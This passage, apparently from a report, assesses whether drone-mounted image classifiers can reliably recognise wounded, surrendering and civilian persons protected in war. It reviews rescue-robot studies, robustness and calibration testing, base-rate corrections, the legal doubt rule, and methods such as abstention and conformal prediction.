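An attacker cannot get data from the enemy's chest straps, so the lower figure is the relevant one for protection. Both figures are very uncertain. The paper does not give the size of the test set, but nearly all its scores are multiples of one seventh, which suggests seven clips or a small multiple of seven. If there were seven, adding the sensor data led the system to classify only one more clip correctly. One error in seven independent cases is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true error rate as high as 52%.

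Another weakness of the sensor data is that some readings may be easier to classify than real ones. Healthy cadets do not have the pulse of a wounded soldier, so the researchers altered these readings with a model trained on intensive-care records. The alterations depended on which injury the cadet was acting, which is what the classifier had to identify. However, one of the video models reached 85.7% without the altered readings.

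Most of the reported confusion was between different injuries, such as head and arm injuries, which matters to a medic but has little effect on protection. The choice of classes is more of a concern, because ATRACT counts crawling as uninjured. The cadets who crawled were imitating healthy soldiers, but in a real battle a person may crawl because of a leg wound.

*Estimation of Human Condition at Disaster Site Using Aerial Drone Images* (Arai, Iwata and colleagues, 2023), a Japanese study, has a larger test and clearer results. The researchers staged fires and rescues at a test site in Fukushima, with twenty extras playing victims, rescuers and bystanders, and filmed them with a drone from heights of 10 to 50 metres. They trained one classifier on 16-frame clips (about half a second) and another on single frames. They tested both on 100 clips of each class from a scenario they had kept out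 of training, then repeated the process with other random selections and averaged the results. The table gives recall.

| Person's true state | Half-second clip | Single frame |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 84% | 85% |
| Moving to safety | 51% | 50% |
| Calling for help | 93% | 85% |
| Unable to move unaided | 47% | 40% |

Recall for clips averaged 69%, but it was 46 percentage points higher for people who could wave than for people who could not move. The classifier often mistook motionless victims for bystanders standing still and labelled them safe. Half a second of video helped a little, and a longer recording might help more, but bystanders can also stand still for a long time. Arai and colleagues suggest adding each person's position relative to the danger.

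The people in the test were disaster victims in ordinary clothes, and none were combatants. The results are still worrying for anyone hors de combat, because the software detected signals well but was poor at recognising people who were helpless.

### The DARPA Triage Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, runs a competition for robots that find and assess casualties in mock disasters. *A Multi-Robot Platform for Robotic Triage Combining Onboard Sensing and Foundation Models* (Hughes, Hussing and colleagues, 2025) describes the University of Pennsylvania's entry in the first two years. A drone located the victims, then wheeled robots drove up to each one, took photographs and measured breathing and pulse from a short distance.

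The team compared three ways of answering yes-or-no questions about each victim: a small vision-language model, an image classifier, and a program that searched for wounds and matched them to body parts. The table gives each method's accuracy on the team's own validation images of volunteers and manikins.

| Question | Vision-language model | Image classifier | Wound search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe bleeding? | 48% | 51% | 44% |
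| Eyes alert? | 81% | 57% | 57% |
| Head injury? | 79% | 69% | 84% |
| Torso injury? | 75% | 52% | 63% |
| Arm injury? | 69% | 55% | 54% |
| Leg injury? | 64% | 36% | 48% |

None of the methods recognised severe bleeding usefully better than chance, which would be right half the time, although the team had trained the image classifier with that problem in mind. Head injuries were easier to recognise, perhaps because wounds there are more conspicuous. The paper does not report missed injuries and false alarms separately, so a high score for an injury may partly reflect how few victims had it.

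In the first year, the researchers used one of their pulse monitors because its readings were believable. They later found that it tended to report between 72 and 78 beats a minute whatever the true rate. As with the default age in the child-labour pilot, the output looked normal because it was close to the average, so only comparing the readings with the true rates of people with unusual pulses could expose the fault.

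The vision-language model in the table has about two billion parameters, small enough to run on the robot. Much larger models may recognise wounds better, but a small drone might not be able to carry the hardware they need.

### What rescue results imply for protection

Arai and colleagues chose recall as their measure because a wrong assessment could leave people in danger unnoticed. The same reasoning applies to a weapon, since lawful attackers, like rescuers, have an interest in not overlooking the wounded. Recall for people who cannot move is therefore the most useful number from this research.

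If a rescue robot reports an injury that isn't there, a medic loses some time, so Hughes and colleagues could report an injury whenever any one of the images produced a "yes". The same mistake in a weapon lets an uninjured fighter escape attack, and that fighter may shoot back. An army might therefore require more certainty before it accepts that someone is wounded, and the same software could then recognise fewer wounded people than it did when used in a rescue robot.

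Rescue tests also omit the most difficult comparison, because the motionless people in them are victims or bystanders, never soldiers lying in ambush. A system could therefore do very well on these tests without learning to tell the two groups apart. An injured person is also not necessarily hors de combat (out of the fight), so researchers would need to label people by whether they can still fight and whether they are doing so.

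Conditions are much more favourable in a rescue, where the Pennsylvania robots could drive up to a victim and ask the person through a loudspeaker to keep still. A high score there is therefore weak evidence that software would work on a drone looking down from 100 metres. Low scores are more informative, because software that cannot recognise severe bleeding from close by is unlikely to recognise it from the air.

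When a classifier correctly identifies an injured soldier in a group, an attacker could use the result either to hold fire or to target the group. The Kyiv Independent reports that Ukrainian soldiers carrying an injured comrade become prime targets for Russian forces, because they move slowly and one strike can hit several people. The injured soldier may be hors de combat, but those carrying him may still be lawful targets.

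## Testing robustness before use

An army should test how well its classifier works in fog or in an unfamiliar town before anyone's life depends on it. Testers have five main ways to do this.

| Kind of test | What testers do | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial corruption | Add blur, haze or darkness to existing images in graded steps | How fast errors grow with one known change |
| Held-out data | Keep a whole place, season or sensor out of training | How errors change in a real setting that is new to the classifier |
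| Staged field trial | Film people who play assigned roles | Errors on real footage where everyone's role is known |
| Simulated scene | Generate images from a computer model | Errors in situations too rare or dangerous to film |
| Failure search | Look for groups of images with unusually many errors | Weaknesses that nobody thought to test |

Testers could use all five for protected persons, but none of the published results below reports errors for protected persons separately. They cover people in general, vehicles, aircraft or everyday objects.

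### Why a random split hides shift

Many developers use a simpler method, shuffling the images in one dataset, training on most of them and testing on the rest. This gives a fair estimate only if the images are independent, which frames of drone video are not.

*Beyond the Performance Illusion* (Patil, Jain and Krishnan, 2026) illustrates the problem using VisDrone, the drone images that Liezenga and colleagues used for fine-tuning. The images come from 288 videos, about 35 per video on average. If a tester picks a fifth of the images at random, the chance that none of a video's 35 images lands in the test set is 0.8³⁵, or about 1 in 2,500. Most of the video's other images go into the training data, so nearly every test image has a training image of the same scene in similar light.

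A classifier that uses snow as a sign of a soldier can pass a test whose images have the same backgrounds as the training images. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026), a study of wildlife cameras, warns of the same effect. One animal sets off a burst of near-identical frames, and a fixed camera photographs the same background for months or years, so test images can closely resemble training images.

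In *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, Venkat and Anjali (2026) tested a small detector on thermal drone images of people, using both the published split and one that held out whole recordings. Judging by the image numbering, the images came from 39 recordings, and every recording had frames in both the published training and test sets. The detector found 32.7% of people on the published split but only 12.3% when they held out whole recordings. They call the comparison exploratory, partly because they had tuned the detector on some frames from the held-out recordings, and they do not attribute the whole gap to the overlap.

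They also checked one release of HERIDAL, a collection of mountain-rescue images, and found that 66 of its 103 published test images were exact copies of training images. Removing the copies changed their own scores by less than one percentage point, because they had already kept whole locations out of the training data.

### Holding out a place, a season or a sensor

Holding out all the images from one town shows how well the classifier works in a town it was not trained on. If the training data include winter images from other towns, this test doesn't show how the classifier would do in winter without that training, so testers need to hold out data separately for each change they care about. If the held-out town also differs from the training towns in season and camera, testers can't tell which difference caused the errors.

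The new town's images may also be harder, so a fall from 80% at home to 60% there does not prove that the shift caused the whole drop. One remedy is to train a second classifier on some images from the new town and test both classifiers on the rest. *WILDS* (2020), the benchmark of real-world shifts, calls measuring the drop "a crucial but subtle question" and acknowledges that practical constraints often rule out the ideal comparison.

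A detection threshold set in one place can fail in another. Venkat and Anjali trained YOLO11n, a standard detector, on the HERIDAL images and set its threshold at one location to allow a fixed number of false alarms per image. At new locations it produced 1.7 to 3.4 times that number. Similarly, a threshold that keeps the false-combatant rate acceptable in one valley could let it rise too high in the next. Pooling results across locations could hide such failures, since one of the 15 test locations supplied 1,312 of the 3,091 people.

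### Darkness, dust and rain in graded steps

Corruption tests give testers more control. In *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) measured how well detectors find people from a drone in the conditions that lead to rescue missions. They applied nine corruptions, each at three levels, to HERIDAL and to SARD, a set of staged rescue scenes filmed from a lower altitude. They chose each detector's threshold on clear images and kept it fixed, since a crew in the air cannot retune a detector every time conditions change. The table gives recall at the most severe level for YOLOv11, one of their three detectors.

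| Condition | SARD (low altitude) | HERIDAL (high altitude) |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 89.1% | 76.9% |
| Rain | 85.5% | 5.6% |
| Sun glare on water | 66.6% | 65.3% |
| Motion blur | 47.8% | 0.3% |
| Smoke | 39.1% | 40.7% |
| Dust | 5.8% | 10.4% |
| Low light | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Smoke and dust lowered image contrast by almost the same amount, but on SARD the detector found nearly seven times as many people in smoke as in dust. Testers therefore can't predict from contrast alone how much detection will drop.

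Vinaykumar and Kamasani scaled rain and blur to the size of the image, so the blur was 100 pixels long on HERIDAL and 16 on SARD, although most people were about the same size in pixels in both datasets. The difference between the datasets in results under rain and blur is therefore probably not due to altitude. Blur results are hard to interpret without knowing the size of the people in the image.

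None of the three detectors found anyone at the most severe low-light level, which is equivalent to dim dusk rather than full darkness. At the mildest level on HERIDAL, Faster R-CNN still found 45% of people, while RT-DETR found none. The people in those images were evidently still recognisable, so the fault was in RT-DETR.

An operator would have trouble noticing such failures. Most of the few remaining boxes still fitted the people inside them, and a frame in which the detector has missed everyone has no boxes, like a frame of empty ground. Glare caused a more visible problem on SARD, where Faster R-CNN's false detections rose from 33 to 655.

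### Do artificial corruptions predict real ones?

Vinaykumar and Kamasani also ran the SARD-trained YOLOv11 on 300 real night images from VisDrone. It found 2 of 759 people, close to the result of the artificial test. But the images showed city streets rather than rescue scenes, and there was no daytime comparison, so it is unclear how much of the failure was due to darkness.

They then trained the detector further on images with the two milder levels of artificial darkness. Its recall at the most severe level rose from zero to 18.8%, but on the real night images it found only 4 of the 759 people. A better score on an artificial test can be of almost no use in the field, particularly when engineers have trained the detector on the same kind of corruption.

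In 2020, Taori and colleagues found a correlation of 0.24 between classifiers' effective robustness to artificial corruptions and their effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (1 would be a perfect linear relationship and 0 none). Some single corruptions, such as changes in brightness, predicted robustness on ImageNetV2 better than the average of many corruptions did. But classifiers trained to withstand those corruptions did not become much more robust on new photographs.

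Later work is more favourable to artificial tests. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) found that some sets of artificial corruptions predict robustness to natural changes much better than others, and proposed a way to choose such sets. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) compared how programs that label every pixel of a street scene perform in artificial and real bad weather. The overall correlation was 0.759, and they conclude that artificial corruptions are a reliable proxy.

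The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Taori and colleagues compared effective robustness, whereas Agnihotri and colleagues correlated raw scores, so programs that were better overall could do well on both tests and raise the correlation. The correlations for single conditions also varied widely, from 0.867 for snow to 0.349 for fog and 0.270 between artificial brightness changes and real night. Fog and night are common in war, so an army would be unwise to rely on artificial versions of them. Corruption tests are better for finding weak detectors with little effort than for proving that a detector is safe to use.

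Large pretrained models are also difficult to test, because an unusual image is a shift only if the training data lacked similar images. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) trained versions of CLIP on different selections of web images. The version trained on natural photographs had much lower effective robustness on sketches and artistic renditions than the version trained on renditions. Testers of a ready-made model therefore need footage that its developers can't have used, such as the unpublished STORE recordings.

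### Staged trials and simulated scenes

A detector that scores well on a benchmark can still fail in the field. Venkat and Anjali report that Manzini and Murphy ran a detector with 84% recall on the HERIDAL benchmark over 18,759 frames from a real search for a missing person. It produced no useful leads, missed members of the search team, and labelled bushes, rocks and branches as people.

In their own trial, Venkat and Anjali filmed volunteers from a drone at a site that was new to the detectors. A person in red walking along bright gravel 117 metres below was among the 16 highest-scoring detections of the best version of YOLO11n in 92% of samples. For a motionless person in earth-toned clothes, seen from 60 metres or higher, the figure was never above 7.5%. A bright vest raised it to as much as 95% at 60 metres and 100% at 90 metres.

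The motionless person resembles a wounded soldier or a hiding civilian more closely than the walker does, so a trial with walkers alone would have dangerously overstated the classifier's reliability. However, the trial was small, and height, pose, clothing and tree cover changed together between clips, so it does not show which mattered most.

Simulation lets testers change one of these factors at a time. *Performance Optimization of YOLO-FEDER FusionNet for Robust Drone Detection* (2025), which is about detecting drones rather than people, lists other advantages, including cheap, exact labels and the ability to simulate bad weather whenever it is needed. It also warns that detectors trained on simulated images can do worse on real ones, and that the size of the drop depends mainly on how good and how representative both sets of images are.

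Simulated scenes are useful for testing how well a classifier recognises protected persons because the program assigns each figure's status. Testers can place an unconscious soldier and a soldier in ambush in identical positions and know which is which. But the designers also decide how a simulated person falls or surrenders, so the test covers only behaviour they have imagined. One way to check the simulator is to rebuild some filmed scenes in it and see whether the classifier makes the same errors in both versions.

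### Searching for unexpected failures

Testers can choose slices in advance only for weaknesses they suspect. Error slice discovery is a way to find others. Software groups test images that have something in common, and testers look for groups with unusually many errors. Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, tried this at TNO with a method that has five steps:

1. They run the classifier on labelled test images and record which answers are right.
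2. A vision-language model converts each image into an embedding, a long list of numbers. Images with similar content have similar embeddings.
3. They calculate the average embedding for each class and subtract it from every image in that class. Subtracting the average tank from a picture of a tank in snow should leave mostly the snow.
4. A clustering program groups images by what is left.
5. A second model receives a collage of ten images from each cluster and describes what they share in at most five words.

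The first test used photographs of 93 dog breeds, which are far more common than military vehicles in the training data of vision-language models. The dog classifier identified 90% of all images correctly, but only 71% of those in one cluster, which the software described as cluttered and blurred. That cluster contained only 14 images, and more than half of all images belonged to no cluster.

Alblas and colleagues next added artificial snow, rain, motion blur, partial blackout or black bars to each dog photograph. The classifier's accuracy fell from 90% to 38%. The method sorted all the images into three clusters, one for snow and rain, one mainly for blur and partial blackout, and one for black bars. The cluster descriptions were mostly accurate, but one included the word "indoor", which a manual check did not support. The researchers did not repeat this experiment with vehicles.

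Their military test used 289 images of vehicles, cropped from three public videos from Ukraine. The classes were types of vehicle, such as trucks and armoured personnel carriers, and included no people. The classifier was right 81% of the time on the first video, 45% on the second and 88% on the third. These results imply an overall accuracy of about 78%, which would have hidden the failure on the second video.

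The method isolated that failure in a cluster of 57 images with an accuracy of 44%. But the cluster's description, "silhouette, color, angle, background, lighting", omits the obvious problem, the poor quality of the footage. Four of the six cluster descriptions mentioned lighting, so they did little to distinguish the clusters. The clusters largely matched the three videos, so a tester could have found the weak video by calculating accuracy for each one. When the team added two other sets of military images, most of the 22 resulting clusters came from a single dataset, and phrases such as "low resolution" recurred in the descriptions.

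Alblas and colleagues conclude that the method is not yet suitable for full automation, though it may help human analysts find and investigate errors faster. The vehicle results support the first claim better than the second. In the vehicle test, the same model classified the images and produced the embeddings, so the search may have missed some of the same differences as the classifier.

The first step also depends on correct labels, so the search cannot find mistakes the classifier shares with the annotators, such as labelling armed herders as combatants.

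Classifiers can also fail because somebody has deliberately manipulated what the camera sees. US policy requires plans to test autonomous weapons under realistic conditions, including possible adversarial action, according to guidance for American testers (Department of Defense, 2025). Manipulation needs separate tests because Taori and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.05) between resistance to deliberately crafted images and effective robustness on new photographs. An independent team should run these tests and report error rates without publishing its techniques. It should also count errors on bystanders, since a system that reacts badly to manipulation may endanger civilians nearby.

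### The operating envelope

Test results apply to an operating envelope, meaning the stated places, seasons, sensors, distances and populations covered by the tests. Venkat and Anjali give the example of another team's thermal rescue drone, which found 38 of 42 people hidden in forest. That result holds for flights at about 35 metres and 1 metre per second, over people who keep still and are warmer than their surroundings. It does not show how well the drone would find people on a fast flight at 100 metres on a hot day.

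The Department of Defense warns that many machine-learning systems lack well-understood operating limits like an aircraft's maximum altitude. An aircraft's behaviour usually changes smoothly within its limits, but a small change in input can suddenly alter a machine-learning system's output, and the system can perform poorly at scattered points within its operating range. For example, the Honda braked better in moderate light than in brighter light. Good results at 50 and 150 metres therefore don't guarantee a good result at 100 metres.

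Ideally, testers would have enough data for every combination of conditions, but some combinations soon contain too few people. Suppose testers have independent recordings of 2,000 protected persons, of whom 80% are ordinary civilians, 10% medics, 6% wounded soldiers and 4% surrendering soldiers. They recorded 70% of each group by day, 20% at dusk and 10% at night, and at each time of day they recorded three quarters of the people from nearby and the rest from farther away. Only two of the 2,000 would then be surrendering soldiers recorded at night from farther away.

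| Group | Day, near | Day, far | Dusk, near | Dusk, far | Night, near | Night, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians | 840 | 280 | 240 | 80 | 120 | 40 |
| Medics | 105 | 35 | 30 | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| Wounded | 63 | 21 | 18 | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| Surrendering | 42 | 14 | 12 | 4 | 6 | 2 |

Showing that the error rate in a cell is below about 1% takes 300 people, all classified correctly, and only one of the 24 cells has that many. Thirteen cells have fewer than 30. The cell for surrendering soldiers far away at night has two, so even if the classifier labels both correctly, its error rate there could still be as high as 78%.

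If testers collected more data in the same proportions, they would need 300,000 people to get 300 in that cell. If they staged 300 people in each of the 24 cells instead, they would need 7,200. Repeating the test across two seasons and two sensors would raise the total to 96 cells and 28,800 people.

Covering every pair of conditions takes fewer tests than covering every full combination. In this grid, 12 well-chosen cells are enough to include each group in each light, each group at each distance, and each light at each distance. *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition* (Lanus and Freeman, 2025) describes how this kind of coverage can help predict when a classifier will do worse in new conditions. A classifier trained on images of aircraft in Southern California did worse in Northern California, but one trained in the north did not do worse in the south.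 The northern images covered more of the pairs of conditions in the southern images than the southern images covered of those in the north.

Covering a pair of conditions shows only that the pair appears in the data, and tests of pairs can still miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions combine. Testers must also choose the right conditions. Lanus and Freeman describe a study of satellite images of aircraft in which the hour of day affected both precision and recall, season affected only recall, and the steepest viewing angle affected neither.

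Some engineers have measured how many of a network's artificial neurons a test activates. *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) reports that later studies found little or no correlation between that measure and how adequate a test is.

### Monitoring in use

Once a system is in use, its operators rarely learn a person's true status promptly. Lanus and Freeman point out that people often use a classifier because no other system can label the same data correctly. In a war, operators may learn someone's status weeks later from a hospital, a family or an investigation, or they may never learn it.

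Late labels are also a biased sample, because investigators are more likely to establish the status of people who were attacked than of people whom the system ignored. These cases can help estimate how often the label "combatant" was wrong, but they show little about people the detector missed. Reviewers can reduce this bias by checking a random sample of all the footage, including frames without detections, though they too will often be unable to tell a person's status from the image.

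A decline in reliability is hard to detect from a small number of cases. Suppose investigators confirm the status of 50 protected persons in a month, and the false-combatant rate has doubled from 5% to 10%. They should expect about five errors instead of two or three. But even if the rate had stayed at 5%, they would see five or more errors in about one month in ten.

Before labels are available, a monitor can check whether the system is still operating within the conditions it was tested for. The Department of Defense describes runtime assurance, in which a decision module assesses whether the classifier is dependable for the current input, for instance by checking whether the image lies outside the range of the training and test data. If the module finds that the classifier is not dependable, the system switches to a less capable but more dependable alternative, which may be a human operator.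 Testers then also have to test the monitor, the switch and the alternative.

Darkness can be simple to monitor. Vinaykumar and Kamasani note that an aircraft can measure the light around it directly, so crews could know when a detector is no longer fit to be the main means of search. No such instrument exists for detecting changes in who wears which clothes, and unlabelled images may not reveal those changes either.

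If engineers retrain a classifier because its performance has declined, earlier test results may no longer hold. For example, training RT-DETR on artificially darkened images raised its recall at the most severe low-light level from zero to 5.9%, but lowered it by more than three percentage points in 17 of the 24 other corrupted conditions. The Department of Defense says that systems that keep learning need repeated tests of their worst-case as well as average performance.

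## Confidence, doubt and declining to classify

Until operators learn whether a label was right, they have little to go on except the classifier's confidence score. The score is useful only if it matches how often the classifier is right, a property called calibration. When a well-calibrated classifier gives labels with a confidence of 0.9, about nine in ten are correct.

The expected calibration error is the usual measure of how far a classifier's confidence differs from its accuracy. Engineers group the classifier's answers by confidence, compare the average confidence in each group with the share of correct answers, and average the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group. Suppose a classifier labels 600 people with a confidence of 0.9 and gets 540 right, then labels 400 people with a confidence of 0.7 and gets 200 right. The gap is zero in the first group and 20 percentage points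 in the second, so the expected calibration error is 8 percentage points.

A low calibration error does not make a classifier useful. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) points out that a classifier can be calibrated if it gives the base rate every time. In a village where 5% of people are combatants, a classifier that gave everyone a 5% chance of being one would be perfectly calibrated, but it could not distinguish combatants from civilians.

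### Confident and wrong

*This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports on a test of an experimental target recognition program, which Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described in 2021. The program first had to find one surface-to-surface missile, using a sensor that viewed it at a slant. It then had to find several missiles with data from another sensor, which viewed them from almost directly above. Simpson said the program was right about 25% of the time, although its confidence implied 90% accuracy. He blamed the training data.

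Military Times repeats both figures and gives the year. The figures come from a spoken account with no sample size, and they concern missiles, not people. The program is also too old to show how accurate current software is, but recent experiments have found the same kind of overconfidence.

A classifier calculates its score from patterns it learned in training, so if it finds a familiar pattern in a new place, the score stays high even when the pattern no longer indicates the class. In *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026) trained two classifiers on chest X-rays from one hospital system and tested them on X-rays from another. One classifier made eight confident false diagnoses of a collapsed lung. In all eight, it concentrated on the upper right lung, as it did in most of its correct diagnoses. Collapsed lungs caused by catheters on the right side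 were over-represented in the training data.

Engineers often try to correct confidence scores with temperature scaling, which divides the classifier's raw outputs by one number chosen on labelled images. Zhang and colleagues chose that number using only 202 images from the first hospital system. At the second, the scaling barely changed the calibration error, but it raised the average confidence of wrong answers in all four combinations of classifier and disease, in one case from 72% to 76%. More images might have given a better number, but they would still have come from the first hospital system.

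Cloud has a similar effect on satellite and aerial images. Lehmann and colleagues tested 16 models on recognising types of land and land use. On two of their datasets, the calibration error of models pretrained on satellite or aerial images rose from about 2 points in clear images to 44 under severe simulated cloud. For models pretrained on ordinary photographs, it rose from about 2 points to only 25. One remedy roughly halved the error under severe cloud but tripled it in clear images.

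Some methods improve calibration after a shift. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025), Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues trained 420 models on eight tasks, from wildlife photographs to mammograms. Classifiers built on large pretrained models were consistently better calibrated after a shift than those trained from scratch. Combining several classifiers also helped, as did adding a few unrelated images to a single classifier's calibration data. But better calibration after a shift often meant worse calibration on familiar images. In *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026), calibration errors exceeded 55 points when classifiers trained on photographs had to recognise sketches, and a new method often brought them below 15. None of these experiments involved protected persons.

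### Correcting for the base rate

Even a perfectly calibrated score becomes misleading when the base rate changes. Suppose engineers trained and calibrated a classifier on equal numbers of combatants and protected persons, and it gives someone a score of 0.95 for combatant. On the training data, the odds that a person with that score is a combatant are 0.95 to 0.05, or 19 to 1.

In a village where 5% of people are combatants, the odds before anyone looks at the image are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. Bayes' rule multiplies the two:

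19 × 1/19 = 1

The odds are even, so the probability that this person is a combatant is 0.5. Raising it to 0.99, or odds of 99 to 1, would require odds of 99 × 19 = 1,881 to 1 from the image, which corresponds to a score of about 0.9995.

| Combatants among the people in view | What a score of 0.95 means | Score needed for a probability of 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 0.99 |
| 20% | 83% | 0.9975 |
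| 5% | 50% | 0.9995 |
| 1% | 16% | 0.9999 |

Checking whether such high scores can be trusted takes a lot of data. A score of 0.9995 allows about one error in 1,900 cases. The formula for error-free tests gives the sample needed to show that the error rate is that low as roughly 5,600 independent people with scores at that level, all classified correctly.

The correction assumes that combatants and protected persons each still look as they did in the training data, and that the engineers know the new base rate. In the earlier example of 2,000 people, 49% of those labelled "combatant" really were combatants under the original conditions, but only 20% were after conditions changed. The base rate was 5% both times, so correcting for it would have given 49% in both cases.

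### The doubt rule as a threshold

Suppose that mislabelling a protected person as a combatant has a cost *a*, and mislabelling a combatant as protected has a cost *b*. If the probability that someone is a combatant is *p*, the label "combatant" has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*a*, and the label "protected" has an expected cost of *pb*. The label "combatant" is the cheaper choice only if

*p* > *a*/(*a* + *b*)

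If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If mislabelling a protected person is 99 times as bad as the other error, the threshold is 0.99, and in the village above the classifier would need a score of 0.9995 to reach it.

A classifier can also abstain, which means declining to give a label. In *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, Liang, Peng and Sun (2024) set out the classic rule, which dates from 1970. The system chooses the label with the lowest expected loss, but abstains if the loss from abstaining is lower. Suppose the loss is 99 for labelling a protected person "combatant" (*a*), 1 for labelling a combatant "protected" (*b*) and 0.5 for abstaining. The system should then use the label "combatant" if the probability that the person is a combatant is above about 0.995, use "protected" if it is below 0.5, and abstain in between. The rule needs true probabilities,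 which Liang and colleagues note are hard to obtain.

An obvious objection is that the law does not weigh lives this way. Article 50 requires attackers to consider a person a civilian in case of doubt, and it does not mention the harm they might suffer if they mistake a fighter for a civilian. If an army could choose *b* freely, it could justify almost any threshold by claiming that an enemy fighter's escape would be disastrous.

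This is a good reason not to treat the formula as a statement of the law. But designers who set a numerical threshold can't avoid the comparison. A threshold of 0.9 implies that mislabelling a protected person is nine times as bad as mislabelling a combatant, even if nobody has discussed that ratio. If the designers write the ratio down, a lawyer or a commander can at least object to it.

Michael Schmitt, a law professor, objects to a fixed threshold for a different reason in *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (Articles of War, 2023). He argues that soldiers seldom use a numerical threshold of certainty when deciding whether to attack, and that what counts as reasonable depends on the circumstances. He thinks attackers may accept more uncertainty when the target would be more valuable, and less when a mistake would harm more civilians.

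That balancing resembles using the cost formula with new values of *a* and *b* for each attack. An uncomfortable consequence is that a civilian who looks like a senior commander would have less protection than one who looks like a foot soldier. A classifier with one fixed threshold would treat the two alike, but the threshold would not reflect circumstances that an attacker has to consider.

### How much doubt triggers the rule?

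States disagree about the doubt rule. When the United Kingdom ratified Additional Protocol I in 1998, it stated that the rule applies only where there is "substantial doubt still remaining" after commanders have assessed the information reasonably available to them. It added that the rule does not override a commander's duty to protect their troops or preserve their military situation (*Ratification of the Additional Protocols by the United Kingdom*, 1998).

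The United States, which is not a party to the Protocol, went further, denying in its 2015 Law of War Manual that customary law presumed civilian status. The Department of Defense reversed this in July 2023. Under the revised manual, commanders must presume that people are protected from attack unless the information available at the time indicates otherwise. They may attack despite some doubt if they act in good faith on that information and take feasible precautions to verify the target.

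Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, both professors at the US Military Academy, criticised the change in another Articles of War post. They point out that the drafters of Article 50 replaced "presumed" with "considered", partly to make the rule easier for soldiers to understand. They think the rule applies only once there is doubt, whereas the revised manual seems to make civilian status the starting point everywhere, and they fear this will make soldiers hesitate. Schmitt welcomes the revision, but agrees that doubt alone does not always rule out an attack.

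The legal starting point matters most when an image contains almost no evidence. Under the revised US text, a blurred figure with no sign of being a combatant is protected. Under Nasu and Watts's reading of Article 50, someone must have a doubt before the presumption of civilian status applies. A classifier that abstains could help to settle whether there was doubt, because its log would record that there was a reason for it at the time.

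Like the treaty, none of these national texts gives a percentage. Armed forces use phrases such as "reasonable certainty" and "near certainty" instead.

### Certifying when to abstain

In selective classification, a model answers some cases and abstains on the rest. The two basic measures are the share of cases answered and the error rate among those answered. A stricter threshold for answering usually reduces both.

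Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, shows how to choose a threshold with a statistical guarantee:

1. Engineers fix a list of possible thresholds in advance.
2. They run the classifier on labelled images kept out of training and count the errors among its answers at each threshold.
3. They calculate an upper limit on the true error rate at each threshold, and widen it to allow for having tried many.
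4. Among the thresholds whose upper limit is below the target, they choose the one that answers the most images.

The widening increases the number of error-free answers needed to certify a threshold. For a single threshold, 59 are enough to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%. Gogulapati compared 315 combinations of method, threshold and sample size, which raises the number to 171. With 1,000 labelled images, the best method classified 85% of the test images and got 2% of those wrong. With 250 labelled images, two of the five methods could not certify any threshold.

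The test used small pictures in ten everyday categories and, despite the paper's title, included no distribution shift. The guarantee holds only if future images come from the same population as the labelled ones. It also limits the error rate only across all answers combined, so a system with a certified error rate of 5% could still be wrong about every wounded soldier it classifies.

Declining to classify works less well after conditions change because it relies on the confidence scores. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) tested it on synthetic data and on tissue images from a new hospital. As the change grew, the classifiers became worse at choosing the easy cases to answer. Under the heaviest simulated cloud, the models tested by Lehmann and colleagues still answered nearly every case, although their average accuracy had fallen to 15%.

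### Detecting unfamiliar images

A system can also abstain when a monitor detects that an image is too different from the training data. This can catch some cases that confidence scores miss, such as an image of a motor tiller when the classifier has no class for motor tillers.

But classifiers also make mistakes on familiar images. Liang and colleagues explain that even a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would miss all of these mistakes. An armed herder, for example, may look exactly like the fighters in the training data, so the detector would not flag the image. Real detectors are imperfect, so they may also reject familiar images that the classifier gets right. In Gogulapati's test, distance from the training examples predicted errors less well than confidence did. That test used only familiar kinds of images, where confidence should do relatively well.

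Detavernier and De Bock measure how wrong a classifier's probabilities could be before its label would change. A label that would survive large errors counts as robust. In their experiments, this measure stayed reliable under distribution shift and with little training data, while ordinary measures of uncertainty became less reliable. They worked mainly with naive Bayes, a much simpler classifier than those used on drone footage, so it is unclear how much the method would help with drone footage.

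### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a list of possible labels instead of a single one. Engineers take labelled images kept out of training and use the classifier's output to score how poorly each true label fits. They choose a cutoff that about 90% of the true labels meet. For each new image, the program lists every label that meets the same cutoff. If the new images come from the same population as the held-out ones, the lists will contain the true label at least 90% of the time on average, a percentage called coverage.

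With two classes, a list can contain "combatant", "protected" or both, and listing both amounts to abstaining. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) gives an example of how little 90% coverage may mean. A system could list both classes for 90% of cases and only the wrong class for the other 10%, and it would meet the guarantee even though every definite answer was wrong.

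A guarantee for each class is much more useful. Engineers can set the cutoff for "protected" using only images of protected persons. If coverage for that class is 99%, at most 1% of protected persons will get a list that leaves out "protected", which limits the false-combatant rate. Guarantees for each class require more data, however. A 99% guarantee needs at least 99 calibration images of the class, and with fewer the method must put that class on every list. A separate 99% guarantee for wounded soldiers would need its own 99 images.

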